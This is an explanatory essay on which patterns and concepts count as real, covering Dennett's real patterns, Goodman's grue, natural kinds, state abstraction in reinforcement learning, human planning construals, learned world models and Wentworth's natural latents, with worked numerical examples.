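Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Suppose Jones uses the bars alone and is wrong 33% of the time. Brown has found some order in the exceptions and is wrong only 5% of the time, but his rule takes longer to apply. If they bet £1 at even odds, Jones gains 34p per bet on average and Brown gains 90p. Jones still earns more if he can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how harmful errors are and how much calculation each pattern requires.

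Compression does rank these two patterns. Brown's exceptions take 258 bits instead of 823, so his description is shorter unless his rule takes at least 565 bits more to state. But this ranking doesn't count the time he spends calculating.

Dennett describes two ways to interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, but they fail on different occasions, and neither interpreter can learn from the failures how to improve. He argues that both patterns would then be equally real, and that no deeper fact would settle which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

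The two interpretations can still be combined to make better forecasts. Suppose Ella makes yes-or-no choices, with both answers equally likely, and each interpreter is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. One forecast gives 0.53 bits of information about her choice. Both together give 0.74 bits, because someone who consults both can be 99% sure when they agree and suspend judgement when they differ. The interpreters conflict only over what Ella believes, which their forecasting records can't settle.

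### A stricter test

James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to count fewer patterns as real. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), they require a real pattern to be *projectible*, which roughly means it can be used to calculate unobserved cases. It must also help to encode some data more briefly than a bit-by-bit list, and it must be indispensable, meaning that no physically possible computer could reproduce those data from a simpler real pattern. They measure simplicity by *logical depth*, the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program.

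Suñé and Martínez show in *Real patterns and indispensability* that this definition admits patterns with useless padding. They construct a dataset by writing a random 600-megabyte string twice. The first 200 megabytes of the string count as a real pattern, since they recur. Adding 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise provides no more information about the data, but the padded version also counts as a real pattern. The definition would exclude it only if something simpler reproduced the whole dataset, and nothing much shorter than 600 megabytes can do that.

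Suñé and Martínez's repair is to call a pattern dispensable if, given some simpler pattern, it doesn't shorten the description of the data any further. This rules out the padded pattern, because its first half alone shortens the description just as much. But it still leaves a very large number of real patterns. They acknowledge that any random string would qualify if someone made a dataset out of two copies of it.

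McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any test can separate real patterns from nonreal ones, because one can write every dataset as any pattern plus a remainder. In measurements of sea level, for example, oceanographers find a bulge at the equator due to the Earth's rotation, a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka due to variations in gravity, and a 20-centimetre difference between the ends of the Panama Canal due to influences such as currents, wind and water density. McAllister argues that since the world causes the whole dataset, something in the world must cause each component, so all patterns are real.

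This doesn't follow. If a scale reads 10 kg, we can write that as 7 + 3 even if nothing on the scale weighs 7 kg. The oceanographers' patterns do show that one dataset can contain several patterns with different causes. McAllister is also right that any cut-off for acceptable noise would be arbitrary, but a forecaster doesn't need a cut-off and can compare patterns by how much they improve the forecast.

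### Green and grue

Two concepts can fit every past observation equally well and still lead to different predictions. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an object as *grue* if someone first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If the date is 1 January 2100, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined in 2100 will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning by induction requires distinguishing terms that can be projected to new cases from terms that can't.

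Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the words one starts with. The word *bleen* means blue if first examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if first examined before 2100, and bleen otherwise", so for them green, not grue, would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

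The same puzzle arises for coarse variables. Consider a lamp that shines either green or blue and has a 10% chance of changing colour each minute. Adapting Goodman's words to something that changes, call the lamp grue when it is green before 2100 or blue afterwards, and bleen otherwise. An agent that knows the time can translate a colour into a grue-or-bleen label and back again without loss. Mutual information depends on the probabilities of a variable's values and not on their names, so a one-to-one relabelling leaves it unchanged. If C is the colour, G the label, T the time and Y whatever the agent wants to forecast, then

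I(C;Y | T) = I(G;Y | T).

The present colour gives 0.53 bits of information about the next colour, and the present label gives the same amount about the next label. The label will probably change at the start of 2100, but an agent with a clock can allow for that. Conditional entropy, statistical complexity and the information bottleneck can't distinguish the two vocabularies either, because they too are calculated from probabilities alone.

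An agent without a clock would be surprised by the label's behaviour in 2100, but this doesn't favour colour, because the agent has no record of 2100 yet. If the lamp kept its usual pattern of labels through the new year, the colour would surprise the agent instead.

#### Adding a prior or a cost of description

A preference for green therefore has to come from something other than information, such as a prior probability. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks that "all emeralds are green" is a thousand times more probable than "all emeralds are grue". Both hypotheses predict the same observations until 2100, so Bayes's rule keeps the odds at a thousand to one until then, however many emeralds people examine.

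Simplicity might supply the prior. In English, the definition of grue must include a date, and picking out one day in a thousand years takes log₂ 365,000 ≈ 18.5 bits. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, green starts with an advantage of about 365,000 to one. But in a language where "grue" is a basic word and "green" has to be defined using a date, grue gets the same advantage.

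Suñé and Martínez note that changing the programming language alters the length of a string's shortest description by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. The choice of language therefore doesn't matter when a pattern saves millions of bits. This bound doesn't help with green and grue, because the difference in their description lengths is itself a small constant. Similarly, in the image with 33% noise, whether the bars save more than 77 bits may depend on how briefly the language can describe bars.

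Andersen argues in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that a definition of "pattern" need not exclude grue, just as the rules of chess need not stop people from losing on purpose. Grue fails in use because scientists need concepts that fit together in measurements and inferences, and the only known way to build a whole science from grue-like concepts is to systematically distort an existing one. This explains well why nobody uses grue, but a community that had started with grue could make the same objection to green.

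Choosing concepts by how easy their detectors are to build raises a similar difficulty. A light sensor can detect green without a clock, but a grue detector needs one, so engineers and animals have good reason to prefer green. That reason assumes that the sensor will work the same way after 2100, and a grue speaker could interpret "the same way" differently.

### Four accounts of the missing ingredient

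#### Evolved similarity

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that an animal can't learn anything unless it already treats some things as more alike than others. A bird that falls ill after eating a striped caterpillar has to generalise from the stripes rather than from the day of the week. Natural selection favoured animals whose sense of similarity led to good predictions.

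But selection can't have favoured green over a version of grue whose date is still in the future, because animals with either concept would have behaved identically so far. Selection would have removed animals whose concepts switched on dates that have already passed, but that is evidence against a switch in 2100 only for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past in the usual respects. Quine could reply that he was using science to explain why induction works, not trying to justify it to someone who doubts all of science.

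Quine thought science could revise our evolved standards of similarity. Colour is conspicuous to people but matters little in fundamental physics, and biologists grouped whales with mammals despite their fishlike shape.

#### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argued that the difference lies in the world. Some properties, perhaps including mass and charge, are *perfectly natural*. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On this view, green is more natural than grue, whatever language people speak.

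If Lewis is right, the puzzle has an answer, but it is hard to see how anyone could discover it, because a community with the wrong concepts could make exactly the same predictions as one with the right ones. Lewis argued that every theory has to leave something undefined, and that naturalness is worth accepting because it helps explain similarity, laws of nature and the meanings of words. His argument gives us a reason to believe in the distinction, but a forecaster could not use it to detect which concepts are natural.

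Lewis's ranking also works better for electrons than for coarse concepts. A definition of money in terms of mass and charge would be very long because, as Fodor stressed, payments have little in common physically. Many useless categories would have shorter definitions and so would rank as more natural than money.

#### Clusters held together by mechanisms

Richard Boyd's account, developed from the 1980s, suits coarse concepts better. Boyd described many natural kinds as clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Robins resemble one another because they interbreed, share ancestors and develop in similar ways. Someone who recognises a robin by its breast can therefore predict its song and the colour of its eggs, even though no single property is essential to being a robin. Grue emeralds form no such cluster, since nobody knows of a mechanism that would make emeralds blue if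 they stayed underground until 2100.

Carl Craver objected in 2009 that investigators have to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins. Neuroscientists who describe the brain mechanisms of memory more finely, for example, will recognise more kinds of memory. This is compatible with Boyd's theory, because he held that kinds are relative to the aims of a discipline. Once those aims are fixed, causes in the world still determine whether a classification serves them. Grouping animals by the first letter of their names would not help a biologist predict their anatomy.

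#### Several classifications at once

John Dupré's *The Disorder of Things* (1993) defends *promiscuous realism*, the view that there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things and that these can cut across one another. For example, botanists long placed garlic and onions in the lily family, while cooks group them by flavour and exclude lilies, and both groupings reflect real similarities.

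Ladyman thinks Dupré's pluralism neglects the unity of science. Ray optics, for example, treats light as travelling in straight lines. This works when the wavelength is small compared with the objects the light meets, and wave optics explains why it works and where it stops working. But theories can be connected even if there is more than one correct classification. Ladyman himself accepts that scientific classifications cut across one another, and that one can model an iron bar either as continuous matter or as a lattice of atoms.

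Another objection is that if any useful grouping is real, the word "real" hardly excludes anything. Dupré answers that a grouping must reflect similarities that support further inferences, and most possible groupings don't. His account is the most convincing of the four for coarse concepts, since the sciences successfully use classifications that cut across each other. It doesn't solve the grue problem on its own, because a grue speaker would count different things as similar.

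### What counts as a planet

Astronomers had to choose between classifications in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union defined "planet" for the solar system. Under its definition, a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to make itself nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Pluto has not done.

Steven Soter showed in *What Is a Planet?* (2006) that a wide gap separates the bodies that meet that condition from those that don't, even though the condition sounds vague. Each of the eight largest bodies orbiting the Sun has thousands of times more mass than everything else in its orbital zone combined. Ceres, Pluto and Eris each have less mass than the other bodies in their zones combined. Astronomers could put the boundary at a ratio of 10 or 1,000 and still count the same eight planets.

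Some planetary scientists, including Kirby Runyon and colleagues in 2017, prefer to count every round body that is too small to be a star as a planet, whatever it orbits. By their definition, the solar system has more than a hundred planets, including large moons. Saturn's moon Titan is wider than Mercury and has a thick atmosphere and rivers of liquid methane. A geologist who wants to predict what a body's surface looks like learns more from its size and composition than from whether it has cleared its orbit.

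Whether Pluto dominates its orbit and whether a small asteroid is round are facts that no vote can change, and so is what else one can predict from these properties. Astronomers choose which property defines the word "planet", and the better choice depends on whether they are predicting orbits or landscapes. Those who disagree about the definition want to predict different things, but they already share a sense of which things are alike. Neither side has proposed a definition that switches from one property to the other in 2100, although such a definition could fit every observation made so far.

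## How an agent's task and limits select its concepts

When an agent's purpose comes with payoffs, we can calculate which grouping serves it best.

### The partition a decision needs

Suppose four kinds of berry are equally common. Eating one is worth 5, 4, −10 or −12 points, depending on the kind, and leaving it is worth 0. An animal that can tell all four kinds apart eats the first two, leaves the others and earns (5 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per berry. An animal that only sorts berries into edible and poisonous earns just as much.

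Now suppose the 5 and −10 kinds are red, the 4 and −12 kinds are blue, and the animal sorts by colour. Eating a red berry is worth −2.5 points on average and eating a blue one −4, so the best policy is to leave every berry. The animal then scores 0, whereas eating only the 5 and 4 kinds would earn it an average of 2.25 points per berry. A dyer who wants red and blue pigment would still do better to sort by colour.

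The value of any partition is

V = Σ P(class) × (average payoff of the best action for that class).

Four of the 15 possible partitions earn the full 2.25 points because they never group an edible kind with a poisonous one. The coarsest of the four has two groups, edible and poisonous.

Measures of information can miss the difference between the two sortings. Each gives 1 bit about the payoff of eating a berry, since all four payoffs are different. If the agent wants to know the best action, the information bottleneck favours the edible/poisonous sorting, which gives 1 bit about that action, over colour, which gives none. But even this measure doesn't account for how many points a mistake loses. Separating the kind worth 5 points from the other three gives 0.31 bits about the best action, and so does separating the kind worth −12. Yet an agent earns 1.25 points per berry with the first of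 these sortings and nothing with the second.

### From the whole model to the best action

Most decisions also affect what the agent faces next. Researchers model such problems as *Markov decision processes*, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

*Bisimulation* is closure that also respects actions and rewards. Two states s and s′ can be in the same class only if, for every action a and every class B,

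R(s,a) = R(s′,a) and P(B | s,a) = P(B | s′,a),

where R is the reward and P(B | s,a) is the probability of moving into B. With one action and a constant reward, this is lumpability. Actions matter because a locked door and an unlocked one stay shut in the same way until somebody pushes them. The reward condition rules out the trivial coarse variable, which never changes, unless every state has the same rewards.

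An agent can often manage with less. In a 2006 paper, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged abstractions on a scale, which they summarise in another paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table applies the scale to the berries, treating each berry as a single decision.

| What states in the same class must share | Resulting classes of berry |
|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of reaching each class (bisimulation) | 5; 4; −10; −12 |
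| Value of every action under every policy | 5; 4; −10; −12 |
| Value of every action, if the agent chooses optimally afterwards | 5; 4; −10; −12 |
| The best action and its value | 5; 4; −10 and −12 |
| The best action | 5 and 4; −10 and −12 |

Coarser abstractions leave the agent more vulnerable to a change of task. A bisimulation still works if the new rewards depend only on its existing classes, but it can fail if they depend on a difference within a class. For example, someone who grouped two berries together because they were equally good to eat may need to tell them apart when making dye.

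At the second level, a state that gives 1 point now can share a class with a state that gives 2 points one step later, if the agent halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. If the agent becomes more patient, it needs to separate them. The third level also depends on the agent choosing well later. Two mountain paths may be equally good for a careful hiker even if one runs beside a cliff, but the cliff matters once the hiker is tired and starts to stumble.

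The fourth level merges the two kinds of poisonous berry. If an animal is so hungry that leaving a berry is worth −11 points, it should eat the −10 kind and leave the −12 kind, but it can no longer tell them apart.

The fifth level can fail even when the task stays the same. Suppose a path on the left leads to a berry worth 5 points but takes half a point of effort, while a path on the right leads to a berry worth 4 points and takes no effort. Going left is better because it nets 4.5 points rather than 4. An animal that classes both berries as edible and values each at the average, 4.5, will calculate that going right is better. It could follow the best plan if it already knew it, but it can't work the plan out with such coarse concepts.

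Walsh and colleagues report that planning with any of the first four abstractions gives an optimal policy, but planning with the fifth may not. In their example, an agent moves on a grid, and its state also includes a colour and a counter. Changing the colour is never worthwhile, but the penalty for doing so depends on the current colour. The third abstraction therefore keeps the colour and the agent's position, the fourth keeps only the position, and the fifth keeps only the horizontal coordinate. Planning with the fifth abstraction in a new task of the same type gives a suboptimal policy.

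### When data are scarce

Exact abstractions are often useless because they can't merge anything when no two situations are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. Abel and colleagues therefore study abstractions that merge situations that are nearly alike.

An agent with little experience may even do better with a grouping it knows to be slightly wrong. Suppose individual berries of each edible kind vary in value with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the animal has tasted n of each. If it estimates the two averages separately, the mean squared error is 9/n. If it pools the tastings into one average, the error is 0.25 + 9/(2n). The 0.25 comes from treating both 5 and 4 as 4.5. Pooling is more accurate until the animal has tasted 18 of each kind. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*,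 by Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, proposes a statistical test for choosing the level of abstraction from a limited amount of data.

### Simplifying a maze

People seem to drop details that don't affect their plans. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) showed participants maps of mazes and asked them to move a dot to a goal. Every maze had the same walls in the middle and several blue obstacles that changed from maze to maze.

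Ho and colleagues call the set of obstacles that a person takes into account a *construal*. To score a construal, they found the best plan for a maze containing only those obstacles, tested the plan in the real maze, and subtracted one point for each step and one for each obstacle in the construal. They assumed that people tend to choose construals with high scores. A person should therefore take into account an obstacle that rules out a tempting route, even if it is far from the route they take, and ignore one that does not affect the plan.

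In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rating rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's probability that people would represent the obstacle. Ho and colleagues also split the 84 obstacles into high and low groups, first by the model's probability and then by average rating. The two groupings were associated (w = 0.52, just above the conventional threshold for a large effect).

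Awareness ratings are self-reports, so other experiments used different measures. In one, the obstacles disappeared once the dot started to move, and 78 people later chose which of two positions had contained an obstacle. When the model's probability was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high. In another, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to see them, and the same increase roughly doubled the odds that they revealed an obstacle.

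People might remember obstacles only because they saw them or passed near them. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed the same images to people who weren't planning, and had others follow a marked trail through the mazes. The model still predicted recall after accounting for what both groups remembered, with a multiplier of about 1.8. It also remained a significant predictor alongside ten alternatives, including an obstacle's distance from the best path.

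These results support the claim that a person's task affects what they represent, but they don't show how people find a good construal. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 possible construals, and Ho and colleagues' program planned with every one of them. Planning once with all seven obstacles would take a person much less effort than that. Ho and colleagues say their model describes the best choice and not the mental process.

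#### Adding objects during the simulation

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a process that requires less computation. A person starts with almost no obstacles in mind and imagines moving along a route. Before each step, they check the scene nearby. If something is in the way, they add it to their representation and revise the plan. Obstacles that haven't mattered for a while may fade from memory.

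When Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze experiments, their model and the best version of Ho's predicted memory about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. Their model was better at predicting which hidden obstacles people looked at, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho's.

They then designed a test to distinguish the just-in-time model from Ho's. Participants predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball was sure to hit some obstacles that made no difference to where it landed, and had only about an even chance of hitting others that made a large difference. Participants remembered the obstacles the ball was sure to hit better than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if people represent whatever affects the answer. The correlation with recall was 0.84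 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for Ho's.

Chen and colleagues chose these scenes to make the models disagree, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that Ho's model usually fails. In their previous experiment with falling balls, the model's correlation with recall was 0.82. But the result suggests that people represent what they come across while working out an answer, including some details that turn out not to matter. The scenes were also simple, with one moving object and everything else still and in view.

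#### The limits of attention

What people represent also depends on where things are. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) found that people who noticed one obstacle tended to notice its neighbours, whether or not those neighbours mattered to the plan. Averaging each obstacle's probability with those of obstacles up to three squares away made Ho's model fit people's awareness better. The averaging didn't help in the paper's new mazes when the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side, so people could attend to that side and ignore the other.

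Surprisingly, people solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from Ho's model. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that this may be because mazes with the relevant obstacles on one side were easier. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that departures from the model are mistakes. A representation may take less effort to form if it includes an unnecessary obstacle near a relevant one, but the model measures effort only by the number of obstacles included.

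It is less clear how far these findings extend beyond mazes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that earlier work on this kind of construal used simple discrete settings to keep tight experimental control.

### Simulating part of a physical scene

People can make inconsistent judgements when they leave an object out of their reasoning. *Broken physics* (2020) reports experiments in which people watched short videos of physical events and rated two things happening together as more likely than one of them happening at all, which cannot be correct. This is a problem for the theory that people predict such events with a complete mental simulation.

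Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, argue that people simulate only the objects they consider relevant. In their videos, a cannonball flies towards a falling ball, which may land on grass or in a hole. People simulate the cannonball when they are asked whether it will hit the ball and the ball will land on grass, because the question mentions it, but they may leave it out when they are asked only whether the ball will land on grass.

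Let s be the probability that someone simulates the cannonball, H a hit and G a landing on grass. The model's estimate for the second question is

P(G) = s [P(H) P(G|H) + P(not H) P(G|not H)] + (1 − s) P(G|not H).

For example, suppose the cannonball hits the ball with probability 0.9, and the ball lands on grass with probability 0.8 after a hit and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of a hit followed by a landing on grass is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A full simulation puts the probability of landing on grass, with or without a hit, at 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If people simulate the cannonball only half the time, their average estimate for landing on grass falls to 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.42, well below the 0.72 they give for a hit followed by a landing on grass.

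Bass and colleagues tested the model with 60 people and 15 scenes and reported an excellent fit with s as the only free parameter. The model is more informative than a general claim that people are bad at probability because it also predicts when the error should be small, such as when the ball is already above the grass on the cannonball's side.

People may also simplify the objects they do simulate. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) compares mental simulation to video games, which may draw an object in fine detail but use only a rough shape to calculate collisions.

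### Which variables will ever be needed?

An agent that builds its representation as it goes can add variables when it needs them. Palessandro (2026) shows in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* that it is sometimes impossible to list in advance every variable a task will ever require, even when the microscopic laws and the task are fully known.

Suppose an agent must predict a particular reading over the next H steps. As with causal states, the coarsest partition that keeps all the information needed for this task groups two microstates together exactly when they produce the same sequence of readings over those steps. The task therefore determines the partition for a given system, but the same task can require a different partition when the system changes.

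Palessandro's example has a display and an endless row of hidden bits. At each step, a controller either copies one hidden bit to the display or sets the display to 0. The agent needs at most three hidden bits to predict the next three readings. If the controller copies bits 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, the agent knows that each bit will matter at some point.

Suppose the controller now runs every possible computer program, alternating among them so that each keeps advancing. Program n receives its own number as input, and the controller copies bit n to the display when it detects that program n has stopped. So the agent will need bit n if and only if program n eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can decide for every bit whether the agent will ever need it.

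A finite system does not have this obstruction. A controller with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle. The agent could follow the controller until that happens and list the bits it used. In practice this may take far too long, since a controller with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. Palessandro accepts that an agent can fail on a finite system for this reason.

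Even in the infinite case, the agent can find out which bits it needs for the next three readings by running the controller three steps ahead. But it can't always establish that a bit will never matter, so the result is a problem mainly for an agent that wants to discard information permanently.

### Learned world models

Some artificial systems learn a coarse representation from data and make predictions within it, without reconstructing every detail of what they observe. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting representations of missing parts of the video instead of their pixels. After further training on about 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects. A system trained this way can predict perfectly but learn nothing useful by giving every scene the same representation, a failure called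 collapse. V-JEPA 2 discourages collapse by using a slowly updated copy of its encoder to produce the prediction targets. LeJEPA, from later in 2025, instead penalises representations whose values don't spread out like a multidimensional bell curve, and LeWorldModel (2026) combines that penalty with a prediction error to learn directly from video frames and actions. Preventing collapse doesn't ensure that the representation suits a particular task, because a system can avoid collapse and predict well by representing something the task doesn't involve.

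### Many tasks, or unknown ones

One objection to explaining concepts by tasks is that people and animals face many tasks, some of which they can't foresee. An agent that fits its concepts to today's task may be unable to perform tomorrow's. Someone who both eats the berries and makes dye from them already has to distinguish all four kinds, because they need to know whether each berry is edible and what colour it is.

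To prepare an agent for new tasks, Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of old ones and keep every feature that mattered in at least one of them. This works if the sample is large, but they warn that a rare task may need a feature the agent has dropped. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees for a distribution of tasks. Both approaches let an agent reuse an abstraction on new tasks if it knows roughly what kinds of task to expect.

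An agent that knows nothing about its future tasks has no basis for choosing which things to group together. Suppose each of four kinds of berry is worth +1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of the others. Once it learns the payoffs, an agent that can distinguish all four kinds will earn an average of 0.5 points per berry. If it must sort them into two pairs, it will average 0.25 whichever pairing it uses. But if kinds from the same plant family have the same payoff in every task, sorting by family earns 0.5. An agent that knows this can choose good concepts without knowing its particular task.

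The maze experiments are compatible with concepts of this more general sort. Ho and colleagues' model explains which obstacles a person represents in a particular maze, but it assumes that people divide the maze into obstacles. That division is useful in every maze, wherever the goal is, so the layout and goal of any one maze can't explain why people use it.

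## Whether different agents arrive at the same abstractions

People who have never met divide a maze into obstacles and open squares in much the same way. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which John Wentworth has developed since about 2020, this kind of agreement is normal because the world has small high-level summaries, and many different agents, including artificial neural networks, learn to use the same ones.

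### Convergence and redundancy

*Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims. The *convergence claim* is that many agents learn similar abstractions. The *redundancy claim* is that these abstractions are functions of redundant or conserved information. Information is redundant if one can recover it from many separate parts of a system. For example, one can work out a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of it, using the atoms' average velocity and their distance from the axle. A single atom's velocity is not redundant, because one cannot work it out from distant patches.

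The convergence claim could be true even if the redundancy claim is false. Agents might form the same concepts because they have similar eyes, common ancestors or the same problems to solve. For example, every safe-cracker has a reason to represent a safe's combination, even though it may exist only in the positions of the wheels in the lock.

The claim that different agents arrive at the same abstractions has weaker and stronger forms. The weakest is that most agents draw on the same small pool of information. Some track a gear's speed and others its temperature, but none tracks the jiggling of a particular atom. A stronger form is that this information divides into distinct concepts, so that speed and temperature are natural concepts but an arbitrary mixture, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature, is not. A further claim is that any general-purpose learner can acquire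 the concepts of any other, as someone who has never seen snow quickly learns what it is when it falls.

### Natural latents

A *latent* variable is one that an agent does not observe directly but adds to its model to explain what it does observe, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a latent Λ as *natural* over two observables, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

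- *Mediation.* X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Each observable alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

One example is a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant one.

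Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is a function of every mediating latent Bob could have if and only if hers is natural.

To see why naturalness is enough, let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's. Given B, the observables are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both equal A, so A is independent of itself given B. This is possible only if A has a single possible value once B is known, so B determines A.

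The redundancy condition is necessary because X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. The same is true of X₂, so Bob could use either one as his latent. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂.

If two agents both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other. The two latents may still have different labels, so this theorem does not help with the choice between green and grue.

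#### A shared bit

Let S, N₁ and N₂ be independent fair coin flips. Suppose the observable X₁ consists of S and N₁, and the observable X₂ consists of S and N₂. Then S is a natural latent, because both observables contain it and, given S, only independent noise remains.

Bob might use all of X₁ as his latent. It mediates between X₁ and X₂, but it also contains N₁, which explains nothing about X₂. Alice can still recover S from it, as she could from any other latent that mediates between them. But if Alice had chosen X₁ and Bob X₂, she could not recover N₁ from Bob's latent.

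Now suppose that noise flips X₂'s copy of S 10% of the time. Call the copy S′. S still mediates perfectly, and X₁ still determines it, but someone who sees only X₂ is left with

H(S | X₂) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

of uncertainty about S. Redundancy holds only to within that amount. The failure matters because S′ mediates perfectly too. If Alice uses S and Bob uses S′, both explain all the dependence and make identical predictions, yet their latents differ one time in ten.

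Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for such errors. If Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med bits of mutual information between the observables, and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another, purely algebraic proof that a mediating latent determines a redundant one. When only one observable is imperfect, as here, its error counts once, so the bound is 0.469 bits, which is exactly Alice's uncertainty about S given S′.

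Larger parts can make the error much smaller. Suppose each observable contains nine copies of S, each with its own 10% chance of being flipped. The majority of the nine is wrong with a probability of about 0.0009, so each observable leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about S. This is why temperature works well as a natural latent for large chunks of gas, even though a single molecule gives a poor estimate of it.

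Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which the error depends on where a boundary falls. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips came up heads, and then does the same with another 1,000. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, because their majority could easily change between batches.

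#### When no natural latent exists

Many ordinary pairs of dependent variables have no exact natural latent. The heights of fathers and their adult sons, for example, have a correlation of about 0.5, and both are roughly normally distributed. In the idealised normal model, any father's height can occur with any son's height. If a function of the father's height always equals a function of the son's, both functions must therefore be constant, and a constant cannot explain the correlation.

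An approximate version does not help much. The best simple candidate might be whether someone is taller than average for their generation, but father and son match on this only two thirds of the time. A constant comes closer to meeting the conditions by Wentworth and Lorell's measure, because it is perfectly redundant and leaves only 0.21 bits of dependence unexplained. But a constant carries no information about height, so when dependence is weak, nearly meeting the conditions doesn't show that the agents share an interesting concept.

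### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if Bob's latent explains all or nearly all of the dependence between the observables. This is hard for an agent with limited resources to achieve. The people in the maze experiments left out obstacles that didn't affect their plans, and an animal may ignore a regularity unrelated to food or danger. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such an agent's concepts will determine Alice's.

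Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions, since close predictions are not always enough. In an example adapted from Wentworth, a channel carries a random million-bit message. Alice thinks it copies the message perfectly, except for a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that it delivers random bits. Bob thinks it delivers random bits, except for a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that it works. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, their predictions are about 50 bits apart, which is small compared with a million. Yet to within about a billionth of a bit, the message is a natural latent for Alice and a constant is one for Bob. A single test message would settle their disagreement, so the example matters less for agents who share plenty of evidence.

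#### Dividing the world into parts

The agents must agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. Chan and colleagues object that a different choice of variables can create or destroy redundant information. For example, two particles might either both be at position +1 or both be at −1. Either position determines the other, so "which side they are on" is a natural latent. Physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and their separation instead, which is an equally complete description. The centre of mass is then +1 or −1 and the separation is always zero, so the two variables are independent and the only natural latent is a constant.

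Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which gives agents a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. He argued that it would make no sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated regions. This is persuasive for distant chunks of gas but less so for the particles, since physicists have good reasons to use the centre of mass, and locality alone doesn't determine how large the parts should be.

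### Gaps and corrections

The theorem is about information and doesn't account for how hard translation is. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent is such a function of Alice's, and no two of her values give the same result, then each latent determines the other, but computing hers from his is practically impossible. Chan and colleagues argue that agents should count as sharing concepts only if translation is reasonably easy. Wentworth agreed and said this was his main current problem. He also accepted their criticism that earlier results, such as the Telephone Theorem, applied only in infinite limits.

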